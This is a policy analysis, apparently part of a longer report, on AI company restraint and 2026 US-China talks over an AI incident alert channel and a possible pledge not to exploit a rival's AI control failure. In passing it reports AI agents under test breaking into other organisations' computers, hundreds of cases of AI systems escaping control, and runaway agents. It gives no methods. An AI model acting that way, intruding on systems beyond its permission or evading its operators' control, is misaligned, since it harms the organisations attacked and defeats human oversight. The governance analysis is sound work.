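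Together with the escape clauses, this supports the view that companies restrain themselves only while they lose little by it. Anthropic weakened its promise when it thought others would not stop, and OpenAI reserved the right to do the same. They halted training in the summer and September after failures of their own systems, so each company had a direct reason to stop and was not acting for its competitors' benefit.

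The more hopeful view is that restraint by one company encourages it in others. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives hiring as an example. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This could spread good practices without any agreement, but the evidence is one chief executive's account of the company's own influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead in this way, which encourages others to race too. Mowshowitz also worries that candidates may exaggerate how much they care about the practice to get hired.

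The exchange of perplexity scores is a better-documented case. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic as having "reciprocated", which it did within two weeks. Publishing a score is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, but companies need a common measure to agree on a common limit. The other responses also required little, since both companies endorsed the employees' letter and Altman welcomed Amodei's essay. So far, competitors have matched each other's statements and published data, but not delays to their models.

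The two announcements of 30 November are harder to interpret. Anthropic had decided on its delay before OpenAI published its proposal, so it was not responding to it. Both companies had suffered alarming incidents and faced calls for regulation, so they could have moved in the same direction without influencing each other. The same problem made it hard to tell how much players copied their opponents in the AI race experiment.

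None of these companies had promised to hold back while a competitor dealt with an emergency, so none broke a restraint pledge by continuing. A company version of the pledge might commit each developer not to expand its largest training run for a few weeks after a competitor reports an incident and stops. If governments gave the companies legal permission to make such a deal, it would directly test whether they would reciprocate restraint, with the evaluators inside each company checking compliance.

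Even a successful deal among American companies would leave out their Chinese competitors. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would probably require an international agreement, because it would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland proposes that the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume development as slowly as they could without losing the race.

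## The US-China talks on AI incidents in 2026

In 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The channel is the most obvious place to add a restraint pledge, but the two governments have published very little about how the channel would work.

### From the May summit to the September agreement

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May. Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun spoke of an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. At this stage, the United States aimed to prevent the misuse of AI rather than AI control failures.

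In July, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers. AI incidents were on the agenda when Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports that the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. A report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions only issues "relating to AI" and calls the exchanges candid and constructive.

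Bessent was more definite the next day, saying in Phoenix Television's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) that both sides had agreed to open a hotline or "incident line". Chinese officials were more reserved. Wang Zhiyuan, a Chinese columnist, writes in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) that the Foreign Ministry told reporters to ask the responsible department, and that even the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the hotline was still a concept. The text that China published on 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, includes an agreement to set up the channel, so Wang goes too far in concluding that China accepted the dialogue but not the hotline.

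The table compares that text with the American one, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), using the passages that Wang and Lonergan quote.

| Subject | Chinese text | American text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Artificial intelligence | Super intelligence |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To discuss risks and benefits | To discuss risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | In November | By November |
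| Channel | For "AI incidents" | For "SI incidents" |

The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's text keeps the ordinary term, though by Wang's account the Foreign Ministry later said that it respected the American one. The difference could matter in an emergency, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while most researchers use it for systems far more capable than people. An official who took the term literally might decide that an escaped agent of ordinary ability did not qualify for an alert.

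China also announced that the two countries' militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, but a control failure that looked like an attack could involve both.

### The Chinese ship

Two days before the New York talks, CNN reported that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier in the year because of a flawed intelligence report prepared with the help of AI. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Later accounts, such as Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), relay CNN's story, so they do not independently confirm it.

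According to Wang, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to assess a cargo ship during the war with Iran, and the resulting report said the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled when a senior analyst reread the report and found it unsound. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesperson said they did not know about the incident. Wang calls the mistake an AI hallucination, but The Straits Times' summary says an analyst misidentified the cargo, so it is unclear how much of the error was the chatbot's.

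Wang also suggests that the near miss led to the incident channel, noting that CNN's story appeared on 18 September, the talks followed on 20 September and the agreement on 26 September. This timing is weak evidence, because the two countries had already agreed on a dialogue in May and the Center for American Progress had proposed an AI hotline before CNN's story. But some American officials had presumably known about the incident for months, so it could have influenced them before it became public.

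The channel probably would not have helped with the ship. Until the senior analyst found the mistake, the Americans did not know they had an AI incident to report, and once they had called off the boarding, the danger was over. A call to ask China about the cargo might have helped, but ordinary military crisis lines exist for that purpose. The incident was also not a control failure, because people were still able to stop the operation and did so.

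### What happened in November

In early October, 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post on Chinese aims for the November meeting. Citing people close to the Chinese negotiators, it lists three tasks. The first is to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. The second is to decide which incidents each side must report, how quickly, what information they must share and what happens if they don't. The third is to involve more countries in governing AI. The second task would bring reporting through the channel much closer to a binding duty. The post is not an official proposal, but it suggests that at least some people on the Chinese side want firmer rules than the September text contains.

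Bessent described the American plans in New York on 10 November, in a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Each government would use the channel to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) explains, so the state whose models were involved would have to initiate contact.

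Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought "minimum guardrails" would be good but had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

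The most specific result came from Treasury Secretary Bessent, who says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This extends the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. It would not have prevented the mistake over the Chinese ship, because people were involved at every stage. It also would not protect a state during a control failure, since a human official in a rival state can still order an attack.

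It is unclear whether the AI dialogue held its own meeting in November. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. The Shenzhen summit may have taken its place, since Bessent had said beforehand that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue. The results officials described after Shenzhen included no rules for the channel. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

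### What the channel lacks

The most basic gap in the September texts is that they do not specify who decides when a threat is serious enough to send an alert. Wang writes that if one side alone wrote the definition, the channel would be less like a telephone than a rope that the other side could pull whenever it liked. Wang cites American press reports that the channel would cover only incidents that might seriously threaten national security, such as sabotage by a runaway AI system, attacks on critical facilities, leaks of technology or the involvement of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Some limit is necessary because, by Wang's account, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, recorded 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July alone, about ten a day, most of which did no real damage.

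Bessent's phrase about each side's own models is also hard to apply because many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. If an American company lost control of an agent based on a Chinese model, each government could say the other should report it. A sensible rule would require the country where the operator is to report the incident, because the operator can shut down the machines and the original developer usually cannot.

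Neither government has announced who will staff the channel. Bessent's Treasury has led the talks for the United States, and China has handled them through its machinery for trade negotiations. This arrangement has helped to get the talks started, but officials who negotiate tariffs are not an obvious choice to take a technical warning at any hour. The choice of people mattered when the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and Brookings reports that the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

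There is also no published procedure for what follows an alert. The receiving government might need to confirm that it has understood, check its own networks, offer help or keep its forces from reacting. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as cited by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University recommends fixed contact points, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). These measures would help establish what had happened, but they would not stop a government that understood the incident from exploiting it.

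The agreement includes no verification, so neither side could check whether the other had reported everything or exaggerated an incident. It also does not limit what a government may do with the information it receives. If China reported that it had shut down its most advanced systems, the United States could tell its intelligence agencies without breaking any published term.

### How far the talks should go

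Bessent has argued that the United States cannot pause AI development because China would not. Lim and Kok offer some support for this, reporting that Beijing has objected to measures that might stop it from catching up. But the published agreements don't mention a pause, so they don't show how China would respond to a firm offer. The Center for American Progress points out that Bessent's argument could mean either that Chinese cooperation would change American policy or that Washington has made up its mind. In November, Bessent also said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A pause that both sides observed would preserve that lead, so this objection applies only to an unverified pause.

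China's main demand, made in the state broadcaster's post, is to separate real security threats from technological competition. The post also called on the United States to prove that any rules would apply equally to American companies, and named Anthropic. The distinction is reasonable for attacks and sabotage, but it does not work for overtaking. If an American company shut down its systems and a Chinese company kept training, Beijing could call this ordinary competition, and in one sense it would be right. The United States could say the same if the roles were reversed. China's distinction, applied strictly, would therefore exclude overtaking from a restraint pledge.

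The Center for American Progress made five proposals before the September talks. Two of them have been partly adopted.

| Proposal | Published result |
|---|---|
| A hotline for urgent AI safety concerns | Agreed in principle, without operating rules |
| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" | None |
| A regular working group on pacing AI development | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with no mention of pacing |
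| A joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public | None, though Bessent expects an exchange of testing methods |
| A joint statement by the two presidents on loss of control and pacing | Separate statements, with China's calling for human control of AI |

The fourth proposal depends least on trust. The think tank argued that the United States might benefit from publishing its safety research even if China did not reciprocate, because Chinese developers could use it to make their own models safer. It also suggested that American officials open the talks with a technical briefing on the attack on Hugging Face and take questions. The briefing would have been a useful test of whether the United States could explain a control failure to China without revealing anything valuable.

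Brookings proposes something much more modest, a regular exchange between technical experts rather than a negotiation over concessions. It rejects a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, for agreements that would place some limits on both countries' AI, and one by the analyst Paul Triolo for a crisis mechanism with red lines on matters such as model theft. Brookings thinks red lines might be possible once the two sides have built some trust. It published this a week before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The attack strengthened the case for rapid alerts but did little to create trust, so Brookings's main argument still stands.

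Under the Brookings approach, each state could still declare on its own that it will not attack during a control failure, but a promise not to overtake the other state depends on that state promising the same.

Lonergan assesses the dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures, which could keep a misunderstanding from becoming a conflict. This is a good argument for having the channel, but it is not enough to support a restraint pledge. Exploitation often involves no misunderstanding, as when a government knowingly copies a rival's runaway model.

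Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, agrees that the alert system could build confidence. But he expects it to do little to reduce competition, because companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage. The arrangement also leaves out companies, although they would usually be the first to know about a control failure.

### Adding a restraint pledge

The easiest addition would be a rule that each government may use an alert only to protect itself or to help. The 1986 convention on nuclear assistance has a similar rule for confidential information. A government could still exploit what its spies had learned separately, but the new rule would make reporting a little less dangerous without requiring either country to slow down its AI development.

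A second step would be to ban new intrusions into the other country's networks after an alert. Bessent and He could not impose this ban alone, because it would require orders to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The part that concerns the armed forces might fit in the planned military memorandum. The ban would also need an end date. For example, an alert could start a 14-day period of restraint that the reporting state could extend only while it kept its affected systems shut down and let the other side verify the shutdown.

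A promise not to overtake would require much more, including limits on private companies' training runs and a way to monitor them. A promise not to extract concessions would be awkward because it would bring chip controls back into the talks, and Wang reports that Greer kept them off the agenda in September. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen summit. If China had been dealing with a control failure that week, Beijing might have seen the move as exploitation, even if American officials had planned it for months.

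China would probably find a full pledge harder to accept, because it is behind and the United States seems more likely to have the first serious control failure. The best-known incidents have involved American companies, though that may be because they disclose more. Suppose the United States has a 30% chance of a control failure in the next few years and China has a 10% chance. Suppose also that when a state exploits its rival's failure, it gains 10 points and the rival loses 20, and that without a pledge each would exploit the other's failure.

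| State | Expected gain it gives up | Expected loss it avoids | Net benefit of the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10% × 10 = 1 | 30% × 20 = 6 | +5 |
| China | 30% × 10 = 3 | 10% × 20 = 2 | −1 |

These numbers are invented, and they leave out the danger that exploiting a failure makes it worse. If that danger would reduce the exploiting state's gain by 5 points, China would give up only 1.5 points by pledging and would be 0.5 points better off overall. Since attacks add much more danger than overtaking does, China might accept a pledge against attacks while refusing one against overtaking.

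The United States has more to gain in this example, but it might still find a pledge harder to sign. Trump opposes rules that would constrain AI, and American officials would have to send sensitive warnings to a government they accuse of condoning large-scale distillation of American models. They would also have to persuade American companies to hold back if the failure were in China. In return, they would get a Chinese promise they could not easily check.

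Washington might offer prompt warnings in exchange. The Center for American Progress thinks that Beijing probably sees the greatest danger in an American company rushing out a model under competitive pressure, and that a rogue AI causing chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. If so, China has a strong interest in hearing about American failures early, and the United States has a strong interest in not being attacked or robbed when it reports them. Each country would get the part it needed most, though the rules would have to be the same for both, since Wang describes reciprocity as China's constant demand.
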